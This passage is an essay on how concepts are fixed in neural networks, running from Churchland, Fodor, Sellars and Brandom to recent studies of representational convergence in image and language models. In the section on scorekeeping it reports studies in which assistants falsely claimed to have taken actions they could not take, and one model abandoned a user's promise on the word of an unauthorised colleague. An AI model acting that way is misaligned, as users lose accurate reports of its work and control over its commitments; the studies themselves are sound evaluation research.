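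|---|---|
| Three hidden units, same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Three hidden units, different encodings of the light readings | above 0.8 |
| 3 to 10 hidden units, same encoding | 0.93 on average |
| Second experiment, light readings compared with list numbers | about 0.3 |

This is good evidence that networks with different sizes and starting weights can end up with nearly the same arrangement if they learn from the same data. The networks weren't simply copying their inputs either, since in the second experiment the correlation between distances in the hidden layer and distances in the input was only 0.23 for the readings and 0.33 for the list numbers.

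The evidence about different "sense organs" is weaker. The decimal and bell-shaped encodings were nearly identical to begin with (correlation close to 1), and the binary encoding correlated at about 0.6 with each. Where the inputs did differ, agreement in the second experiment fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to the shorter training, which may be right, since agreement was higher in the first experiment. All the networks also learned from the same five colour labels, which people had chosen. Researchers have since used related measures on much larger models that shared no such labels.

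Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, were not persuaded and argued that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. If a woman wants a diamond and believes a shop sells diamonds, that explains why she goes there. The explanation fails if she believes it sells imitation diamonds, however similar the stones are. Things are also similar only in particular respects. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions.

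They also thought that Laakso and Cottrell had compared the wrong kind of space. A dimension of a neural space is the activity of one unit, while a dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as hardness, so matching neural spaces doesn't guarantee matching meanings. Fodor and Lepore imagined two people who agree about how hard, black and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of a rock are identical in the three dimensions they share, but it would be odd to say that they have the same concept.

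The distance measure can handle part of this example. A network that treated rocks as animate would probably place them near animals, and a comparison that included turtles would reveal the difference. A researcher who left animals out of the inputs could miss it, so the result depends on which inputs she chooses.

Churchland replied that he was comparing the abstract organisation of two systems, which very different brains or machines could share. But he conceded that Laakso and Cottrell had known which points to pair up only because they knew which colour had caused each one. That was awkward for a theory in which meaning depends only on internal distances. He proposed ignoring the colours and matching the spaces by shape. His method lays the longest line in one set of points over the longest line in the other, then rotates one set, or its mirror image, until the points coincide as closely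 as possible. Points that end up together count as having the same meaning.

The two whale networks show how this can go wrong. Both have the same three distances between points, so their triangles fit perfectly once one is flipped over, but the fit puts one network's tuna on the other's cow. Such coincidences should become much rarer as the number of points grows. Churchland accepted them in principle, holding that a map of canals on Mars and a map of the Los Angeles freeways would have the same content, in his sense, if their shapes matched. Isaac raises the difficulty with a simpler shape, noting that some hexagons represent France and others don't.

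### What makes a state mean "dog"

The obvious addition is a causal link to the world, so that a state means "dog" because dogs cause it. Fodor favoured a causal theory himself, but he showed that causes alone aren't enough. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a brain state that dogs normally cause and that a horse in poor light sometimes causes too. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or horse in poor light", and someone who has it on seeing the horse has made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A related problem is which cause to pick, since the pattern of light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause the state.

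A researcher faces the same problem if she finds a feature in an image model that is active for dogs and also for horses in dim photographs. She can count its activation for horses as an error only if she has some other reason to think the feature represents dogs.

Fodor's solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. A horse triggers the dog state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if horses never did. Churchland objected that no law of nature connects brain states with things like dogs or socks. A child can tell a sock from a mitten or a tea cosy only by knowing a good deal about all of them, and for Churchland this knowledge is part of the concept. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defended Fodor by replying that the knowledge can be part of the causal route from the sock to the state without being part of what the state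 means. This defence is fair, but it leaves anyone who studies a trained network with a difficult counterfactual to test about what would trigger a state.

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan turned to functions, because a thing can have a function and still fail to perform it. A diseased heart has the function of pumping blood even when it can't. Similarly, a state could have the function of indicating dogs and sometimes respond to a horse by mistake. Dretske thought a state acquires this function when it carries information about something and the organism comes to use it to control behaviour because it carries that information, which can happen through individual learning. Millikan put more weight on whatever uses the state, and on the conditions that allowed past uses to succeed. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water to make other beavers dive. The slap means danger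 even if most alarms are false, since diving helped only when the danger was real.

The standard difficulty for theories that base content on history is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. The copy behaves like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on Millikan's theory its states would have no content. Language models didn't evolve by natural selection either. Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises what works. In Shea's theory, functions can come from learning and design as well as from evolution, provided that the states help the system to succeed.

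OthelloGPT fits Shea's account well because its distinction between "mine" and "yours" helps it predict legal moves. If the network marks a disc as "mine" when the disc is "yours" and then predicts an illegal move, the account gives a reason to call the marking an error.

It is harder to determine what a language model's state for whales represents. Training rewarded better predictions of the next token, so the state's function could be to track whales or just the words that appear near "whale". Either would explain the same improvement in prediction. The difference between the two functions is smaller in OthelloGPT, since the board determines which moves are legal. Landau and Keren think researchers need to identify the states that carry content, trace what later parts of the network do with them, and show how those states contribute to success or failure at a task. They argue that researchers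 can't determine what either of two networks represents from similar distances in both.

On all of these functional theories, something other than the learner's choice determines the content of its representations. Survival and reproduction play this role in evolution, and the loss function, which people wrote, plays it in machine learning.

### Whether learning can add anything new

Fodor went further and denied that anyone learns basic concepts. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, calls this position "mad dog nativism". Fodor argued for it in *The Language of Thought* (1975), assuming that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and testing it against examples. If an experimenter invents the word "miv" for things that are red and square, a learner looks at some cards and succeeds when she arrives at the hypothesis that red, square things are miv. But she couldn't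 have framed that hypothesis unless she could already think of something as red and square, so she has only learned a new word for a concept she already had.

Fodor applied the argument to logic as well. Someone whose thoughts contain only "and", "or" and "not" can't learn "all" by testing hypotheses, because the correct hypothesis would already have to use the concept "all". He concluded that this kind of learning can't enable a system to express anything it couldn't express before, so concepts that aren't built out of others must be innate, even if it takes experience to trigger them. Since Fodor thought that few words have real definitions, he had to count most everyday concepts as innate, notoriously even "carburettor".

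Churchland's networks look like a counterexample to Fodor's argument. Laakso and Cottrell's networks began with random weights and ended with regions for five colours, without formulating a hypothesis. Fodor could reply that every setting of the weights amounts to a hypothesis, and that training only selects one from a range the designers had already fixed. This is true, but it makes "innate" mean very little, since an untrained network that could learn to recognise whales doesn't yet treat whales differently from anything else. Fodor's argument may show that a network's design limits which concepts it can acquire, but training still determines which of them it does acquire.

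The psychologist Susan Carey defended the view that children undergo conceptual change. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she described a process called bootstrapping, and her main example was the whole numbers. Infants can keep track of three or four individual objects and can roughly compare larger quantities, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. At around two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" much as they would a nursery rhyme. On Carey's account, the list is at first a placeholder, whose words have an order but almost no meaning. Over the next year or more, children work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". A child at this stage who can hand over two toys on request may grab a handful when asked for five. Eventually the child notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object, and can then work out what the other number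 words on the list mean.

Defenders of Fodor reply that a child who notices this pattern must already understand "next" and "one more". Another objection, raised by the psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues in 2006, is that the child's evidence also fits a number system that starts over after a certain point, like the hours on a clock. This is close to Goodman's "grue" problem and suggests that the child must already favour the ordinary numbers in some way. Carey agreed that children start with a good deal of innate structure, but she claimed that the finished concept of number can express things that none of its ingredients could. Fodor's argument rules this out only if every step in learning has to be a hypothesis that the child can already state.

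## Sellars and Brandom on answering for one's concepts

Carey's two-year-olds can recite the number words before they know what most of them mean. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom argued that, besides having the right words, a speaker must know what they commit her to and be able to defend them. If they are right, how a learner acquired a concept matters less than whether she can answer for it.

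### The myth of the given

Sellars attacked the idea that knowledge of the world rests on a foundation of things that are simply "given" in experience. In one common version, looking at a ripe tomato produces a red patch in the mind, and having the patch there is already a way of knowing that it is red. Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, which began as lectures in London in 1956, pointed out that defenders of this idea held three views that cannot all be true:

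- Anyone who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inferring it, that the patch is red.
- Nobody has to learn to sense red patches.
- People do have to learn to know that something is red, or that anything is of a certain kind.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If a newborn can sense red, and sensing red is a way of knowing that something is red, then the newborn has this knowledge without having learned anything. Most philosophers in this tradition believed that all classifying takes learning, so they could hardly give up that claim. Treating sensing as learned would separate sensing a red patch from ordinary sensations such as tickles and itches. The option that gives up the least is to accept that sensing something is not yet knowing anything about it. Sellars wrote that a baby can have the sensation of a red triangle without seeing that anything in front of her is red and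 triangular.

Later in the essay, Sellars argued that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. A thermometer may measure temperature more reliably than any person, but it can't give reasons for its reading.

Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, compared a person who reports that a ball is red with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees red things. Both sort things reliably, but so do a thermostat and a lump of iron, which rusts in some surroundings and not in others. The parrot differs from the person because it doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" or implying "That's coloured". For Brandom, having a concept means being able to tell in practice what follows from applying it and what applying it follows from, so it is impossible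 to have only one concept.

Reliable sorting still matters on this account. Brandom reads Sellars as dividing observation into two parts: a reliable response to the world and a place for that response in reasoning. The parrot has only the reliable response, and so does an image classifier that outputs "whale" for photographs of whales and does nothing else with the label. Churchland would say that a network with a well-placed region for whales has the concept, but Sellars would say it has only a good detector.

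The inferences that give a concept its content need not be logical. Anyone who knows what "east" and "west" mean can infer from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, without any training in logic. Sellars called these material inferences. Brandom used them to explain logical validity, whereas many philosophers had treated them as logical arguments with a missing premise. On his account, people can first tell good inferences from bad ones, and the logically valid ones are those that stay good whatever non-logical words are swapped in. Inferring "it breathes air" from "it's a whale" would then be part of grasping what a whale is.

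### Keeping score

Brandom described conversation as a game in which speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements. A commitment is a claim that a speaker has to stand by, along with whatever follows from it. As *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains, someone who says that a figure is rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal. An entitlement is the right to make a claim, which a speaker has if she can give good enough reasons for it. A sailor who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to say that a storm is probable, but a rising barometer can cancel that entitlement. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other.

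Suppose that Ana, a fisheries clerk, and Ben, a biologist, are looking at a small whale in a net. Ben keeps score like this:

| What happens | Ana's commitments | Ben's commitments | Ana's entitlement to "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says the animal is a fish. | It is a fish, so it has gills. | None yet | Ben grants it for now. |
| Ben says it has no gills and asks why she calls it a fish. | Unchanged | It has no gills. | She needs a reason. |
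| Ana answers that it swims and lives in the sea. | It also swims and lives in the sea, and such animals are fish. | Unchanged | It depends on whether her reason is good. |
| Ben agrees that it swims and lives in the sea, but says the same of seals, which Ana calls mammals. | Unchanged, but now in conflict with what she says about seals | It has no gills, swims and lives in the sea. | She has lost it. |
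| Ana takes back "fish" and says the animal is a mammal. | It is a mammal, so it breathes air and suckles its young. It still swims and lives in the sea. | Unchanged, unless he accepts her new claim | She no longer claims it. |

Ben counts Ana as committed to the claim that the animal has gills, though she didn't mention them, because he takes this to follow from "fish". Ana keeps her own score, which may differ from his, and many arguments are about whose score is right.

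Another way out would have been to say that in the fishery's records "fish" covers everything that comes up in a net, with or without gills. She would then keep the word but drop the commitment to gills, and Ben could accept this use for licensing boats while rejecting it for anatomy. Quine thought there need not be an answer to whether such a speaker has changed what she means by the word or what she believes. Scorekeepers don't need an answer, because either way they record what she is now committed to.

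### Language models as players

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argued that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models better than theories based on reference to the world. A model learns the step from "apple" to "fruit" from the way people write, not by formal proof from the rule that all apples are fruit, which makes the step a material inference. The theory also lets philosophers study what a model's words mean without first deciding whether it has intentions or consciousness, because Brandom explains thought in terms of public language.

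Fodor and Lepore's objection to theories of this kind was that people may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" because of what they know about cows, even though danger is not part of what "brown cow" means. Arai and Tsugawa reply that the objection assumes the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which Quine attacked, and that a model's training text doesn't mark that distinction. This answers the objection, but it leaves no way to tell which inferences a model would have to lose before it lost the concept.

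People can test how well a particular model has mastered its inferences. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, mentions that Google's Gemini 1.5 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Anyone who understands "mother" and "son" can infer the second fact from the first, just as anyone who understands "west" and "east" can infer that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh from the fact that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton. Gemini 1.5 is several generations old, and Queloz thinks that networks have largely met the older challenge of recombining familiar concepts. The case still shows that a system can use a word fluently in some contexts and fail to draw an obvious inference from it.

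Brandom's theory also requires norms, since a speaker can draw an inference that she ought not to draw. Arai and Tsugawa find these norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa interpret a low score as a sanction, like a community's disapproval of a bad move. In some versions a language model rates the answers, so they describe a normative practice with no people in it.

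Brandom himself pointed out that a theory that explains norms by speakers' dispositions can lose the distinction between what speakers do and what they ought to do. This is a difficulty here because training of this kind works by changing dispositions. Arai and Tsugawa borrow an answer from the philosophy of law, where an outsider sees a rule as a regularity and a member of the community sees the same rule as a reason. That is a fair description of human norms, but it resolves the difficulty for a model only if the model can take up the member's point of view. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether it can, and they list whether models use concepts rationally at all as an unsolved problem. They also note that Brandom's theory deals with whole claims, whereas networks compute with continuous activations.

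Some philosophers doubt that chatbots make claims at all. On a traditional view, an assertion is something a speaker decides to say, and it may or may not match what she believes. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) responds that people can call a chatbot's statements "quasi-assertions", but that this wouldn't by itself show that chatbots communicate differently from humans. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots couldn't apologise even if they could assert things, because repeating other people's first-person language doesn't produce first-person beliefs. If so, a chatbot that writes "sorry, I was wrong to call it a fish" has corrected a sentence without taking responsibility for it. But Ana only had to take back a claim and accept what followed, not apologise to Ben.

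### Whether people must always keep the score

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, starts from the same theory and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Arai and Tsugawa. Models supply candidate moves and people decide their standing. He says that three conditions hold whenever a person deals with a language model:

- Only the person determines whether an output is correct.
- Only people bear the commitments and answer for the consequences.
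- An output has no practical standing until people take it up.

If Ana had been a chatbot, Ben would have been keeping score for both sides. A false statement from a chatbot would not be a broken commitment, because the chatbot never made one. Fenoglio thinks human feedback doesn't change this, because a model that has learned to avoid an answer has not learned why people disliked it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's vocabulary to describe a practical risk of chatbot text. When a text states something more strongly than the evidence allows, readers may use the claim as a premise, and the errors spread through arguments that the original speaker never has to answer for.

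Fenoglio insists that no increase in capability would alter the three conditions. His test for making a commitment is "positional": it concerns a speaker's place among other people. She must be open to challenge and sanction, and must bear the consequences if she loses her entitlement. No test of behaviour could show that a model meets this standard. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in such a position, and rules out only that a model could put itself there.

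That concession weakens the contrast with people, because they can't make themselves answerable on their own either. A trainee biologist becomes answerable for her identifications when colleagues start to rely on them and question them, and stop consulting her if she is often wrong. Her skill gives them a reason to treat her this way, but she is answerable because they do. Fenoglio also appeals to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no fact about an isolated system settles whether it is following a rule correctly. This argument is strong for isolated systems, but a model is not isolated if its users rely on it and correct it.

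Institutions would still need a model that can keep track of what it has said. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to scorekeeping in simulated workplace chats. For example, an AI assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once an agenda is final, and someone then cancels. Only Alice, a person she has named or someone authorised by company policy can release the assistant. Without a stated policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of runs when Alice herself had cancelled, often after acknowledging the cancellation a few turns earlier. The larger Qwen3.8-27B kept track of events better but dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague with no authority told it to.

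The researchers then had models keep a written ledger of their promises. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of the promises that Alice or her delegate had cancelled, down from 67%. But without a rule about who could cancel, the five models that kept ledgers recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. The ledger and the rule worked best together. With both, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 43% with the ledger alone and 49% with the rule alone. Adding the ledger to the rule raised the other four models' scores by 4 to 10 percentage points.

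So developers can supply part of scorekeeping from outside, with a memory and a paragraph of instructions. The experiment doesn't test the hardest part, which is judging reasons. A rule can state in advance whose words make a promise lapse, but whether Ana should give up "fish" depends on how good Ben's reasons are. A stranger with the same reasons would have had an equally strong case.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Commitments* how much a model's commitments depend on the system around it. They call a promise empty if nothing in the system could carry it out, such as a promise of a reminder from a chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it. They tested assistants on 293 requests for some later action. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open models promised actions they couldn't take, or falsely reported having taken them, in 45.9%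 of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model that also judged its own answers, did so in 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked a question instead. By this definition, a chatbot with no memory between conversations makes an empty commitment when it agrees to count whales as mammals from now on. If it had a memory, it could keep that promise, provided that it saved the change. Tang and colleagues found that every model they tested sometimes made promises without using the tool needed to keep them.

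Sanctions are harder to supply. A museum could let a model label its specimens and withdraw the job after too many mistakes, and the model would lose its standing just as a curator would. The curator would mind and would probably take more care beforehand, but nobody has shown that a model minds such a loss, and the financial loss would fall on the company that sold it. A model can undergo a sanction if the sanction only has to change whom people trust, but memory and better rules won't be enough if it has to matter to the one who undergoes it.

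On uptake, Fenoglio holds that an exchange between models has no standing unless a person eventually reads it or acts on it. He reasons that only people take part in the practice of assessment, which Arai and Tsugawa dispute. Most present uses of language models do lack uptake in this sense, but his argument doesn't show that the lack is permanent. Much of it comes from how people build and use these systems. That leaves the questions of whether a model can judge reasons for itself and whether anything is at stake for it.

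### Whether the answers hang together

Queloz proposes a demand that people can check without settling a model's position in society. He thinks that explaining how a network produced an output serves its developers more than its users. Users need the output to fit with everything else the model says, which he calls systematicity. This ideal combines six demands:

- explicitness, or spelling out what would otherwise stay implicit
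- consistency, or freedom from contradiction
- coherence, so that statements support one another
- comprehensiveness, or leaving no gaps
- principledness, so that particular judgements follow from general ones
- parsimony, or using few principles

A model is inconsistent if it classifies whales as mammals in one conversation and as fish in another for the same purpose. It may avoid contradiction by using a new principle for every animal, but then it fails on parsimony, and nobody could predict how it will classify seals.

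Explaining a model's mechanism would not fix either fault. Researchers might trace which features lead a network to call one whale a fish and another a mammal, but the classification would still be arbitrary. A model whose workings nobody understands could also classify animals by applying a few clear principles consistently. Queloz connects this with accountability, using the example of judges and hospital ethics committees. People expect them to show how a decision follows from principles they apply to everyone, so that those affected can check whether they treated similar cases alike.

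The demands can conflict, since covering every case may take more principles, and Queloz doesn't think every system has to satisfy them all. How much systematicity a model needs depends on the model, who its users are and what they want to do. A program that summarises documents only needs to be faithful to the document, but one that helps decide which animals receive legal protection should be able to give a reason why porpoises are on the list if dolphins are.

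Systematicity is not enough for accountability, however. MYCIN could display its rules but could not weigh an objection to them. The tidy principles a language model produces may have little to do with how it classifies, and experiments on self-report have begun to test whether they do. But without systematicity there would be little to hold a model to, because an objector who defeated one of its reasons would receive another.

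### What accountability for a category requires

For a model to be accountable for its category of whales, all of the following would have to be true:

- **Sorting:** It recognises whales reliably, including kinds that were rare or missing in its training data.
- **Inference:** It concludes from "whale" that an animal breathes air, and treats "whale" and "has gills" as incompatible.
- **Reasons:** When someone asks why whales are mammals, it gives reasons, and those reasons also affect how it classifies animals.
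- **Consistency:** What it says about whales fits what it says about seals and tuna, in other conversations too, unless it can point to a difference in purpose.
- **Judgement:** It gives up a classification in response to a good objection and keeps it when a user merely insists.
- **Repair:** When it withdraws a claim, it also withdraws the conclusions that depended on that claim, and the correction lasts beyond the conversation.
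- **Scorekeeping:** It keeps track of other speakers' commitments as well as its own, and challenges them when they conflict.
- **Standing:** People rely on its classifications, bring their objections to it as well as to its developers, and stop relying on it if it can't answer them.

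## Whether the world pushes all models towards the same concepts

If whales resemble cows more than tuna in most of the ways that help with prediction, any learner that predicts well may end up grouping them with cows. Training would still fix a model's concepts, but the world would already have determined which ones, and the developers' choices of data, design and loss would matter less as models improved. Some of Goodman's critics held a similar view about people, believing that facts about the world favoured "green" over "grue". Some researchers have looked for this convergence in trained networks, and others have tried to prove when it must happen.

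### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, training task or type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners know real things only by their shadows on a wall. Under this hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same model of the world that produced them.

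Laakso and Cottrell had compared networks by all the distances between their activations. Huh and colleagues looked only at each input's nearest neighbours. They gave n pictures to an image model and the n matching captions to a language model. For each pair i, they listed the k pictures nearest to picture i and the k captions nearest to caption i, and counted the items on both lists. With N_A(i) and N_B(i) for the two lists, the score is an average over all the pairs:

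score = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

It runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated networks would get k/(n − 1) on average by chance.

The two toy whale networks, each with one direction stretched threefold, show how the measure works. With k = 1, their neighbours are:

| Animal | Nearest neighbour, mammal direction stretched | Nearest neighbour, water direction stretched | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
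| Whale | cow | tuna | 0 |
| Tuna | whale | whale | 1 |
| Cow | whale | whale | 1 |

The score is 2/3, above the 1/2 expected by chance, even though the correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.38. The tuna and the cow count as matches only because the collection contains nothing closer to them than the whale.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on a set of 19 classification tasks gave the images similar neighbours, while weak models differed more from one another. They then compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the image models. But the highest score was only 0.16, and they left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a sign of major differences.

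"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network that has to do more tasks has fewer representations available to it. A larger network is more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should stop large ones from finding complicated and idiosyncratic ways to do the same task.

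They also described an idealised world in which convergence is certain. It consists of separate events, and a learner sees which observations tend to occur close together. One common family of training methods, called contrastive learning, rewards the learner for making the similarity between observations a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a)P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If whales and calves occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. Suppose every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. Any two captions then occur together exactly as often as the matching pictures, so a learner that sees only pictures will arrive at the same similarities as one that sees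 only captions.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond so exactly. Huh and colleagues pointed out that a caption can't convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". Colours come closer to an exact correspondence. When the researchers arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in photographs, and colour words by their similarity in language models, both layouts roughly matched how people perceive colours.

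### Shuffled captions and larger collections

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities in two spaces at once, gives unrelated networks a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers require 768 comparisons, so the highest score is partly due to chance.

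Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeating the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the level c that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time and rescaled the real score s to

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or to zero if s was below c. In an invented example, a small model scores 0.40 against a chance level of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 against 0.40. The raw score goes up, but the calibrated score goes down, from 0.20 to 0.17.

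Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. When they measured alignment with CKA, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. When they measured it by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. But the distances did not match across models, even among close neighbours. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near which others. They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same distances between all inputs would also have the same neighbours.

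Two models that agree on an item's nearest neighbours may share only a coarse measure of similarity. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are the nearest 1%, and some of them may be included only because the collection has nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with cars. In a small collection, an image model and a language model may both match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

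When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned pictures, agreement between one image model and one language model about the ten nearest neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept far more of their agreement, so the size of the collection can't be the whole explanation. When they compared the nearest 1% instead (10,000 pictures in a collection of a million), agreement between the image model and the language model hardly changed as the collection grew.

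Language models might miss finer similarities because short captions leave out so much. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Even then, image and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image models, on a measure that compares the ranking of all the distances.

They also checked whether the original trend had continued, using 55 language models that included recent ones. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and general knowledge were no longer more aligned with vision, though the trend partly continued on the older tests of text prediction. This check matters because the 204 pairs contain only language models from 2023 or earlier.

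The best-supported conclusion is that image and language models share broad categories. Both would probably put whales nearer to cows and tuna than to cars. These results give no evidence that models are converging on finer distinctions, such as whether whales are nearer to cows or to tuna.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so either difference could explain their result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences by using a global measure that ignores distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. For n inputs, each network's tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the proportion of these that appear in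 both trees.

They then made both the neighbour score and the tree score sensitive to distance, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are the distances in the two networks, adjusted for the overall scale of each, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. In both toy whale networks, the tree runs from tuna to whale to cow, so the tree score is a perfect 1. But the tree's two links have lengths of 6 and 2 in one network and 2 and 6 in the other. Each link gets a weight of 1/3 with τ = 1 and about 0.00002 with τ = 0.1.

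You and colleagues used the same 204 pairs and the same kind of calibration. Every pair shared more of its tree than chance would explain, and the overlap generally increased with the size of the models. Requiring the distances to agree had almost the same effect on both measures:

| Strictness | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% |
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
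| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

As the test got stricter, the increase in scores with model size also flattened out. This is more informative than the drop in the scores themselves, which a stricter test is bound to cause. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. The researchers concluded that networks converge on local and global relations, and much less on distances.

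The conclusion about distances looks sound, but the one about global structure is weaker. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that the image and language models shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbour score for k = 1, which probably explains why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between their two measures. The models also shared more of the other links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number increases with model size.

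Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration. When researchers repeat the search for the best layers on shuffled data, the layer most prone to chance matches sets the threshold, even if the real match is in another layer. For the LLaMA family of language models, this changed a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its original direction. So global convergence is still an open question.

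Their mathematical results suggest that even unlimited data might not determine the distances. In one idealised case, two learners with different contrastive objectives and unlimited data end up with all the distances in exactly the same order, from smallest to largest, but with different values. In another, a simple linear network, the random starting weights affect the distances however much data there is, unless the developers add a penalty on large weights. These cases show that the training method can affect how much more alike some things are than others, even when the world fixes the order. Several of the predictions failed in ordinary trained networks, so the cases only show what is possible.

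### Natural latents

Experiments can show that particular networks share concepts, but not that every good predictor must. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem that comes closer to that general claim. It is part of Wentworth's work on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that a few quantities summarise most of what is useful for predicting the world, that many kinds of mind would discover them, and that human concepts often match them.

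A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what it observes. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models make the same predictions about the observations but may use different latents to explain them. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** For anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
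- **Redundancy:** Either observation is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. A physicist can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once she knows it, she can learn almost nothing more about the exact state of one portion from the exact state of another some distance away.

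If Alice's latent Λ is natural, she can work it out from any latent M that Bob might use, provided that M also satisfies mediation. To see why, suppose M has the value m, and let p be the probability, given m, that Λ has a particular value a. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given m, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent given m, and the probability that both equal a is p². But both always equal Λ, so that probability is also p. Since p = p², p must be 0 or 1. Each value of Λ is therefore either certain or impossible given m, so m determines Λ.

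Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It trivially satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. A latent that Alice can always work out from Bob's must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same argument, of X₂ alone.

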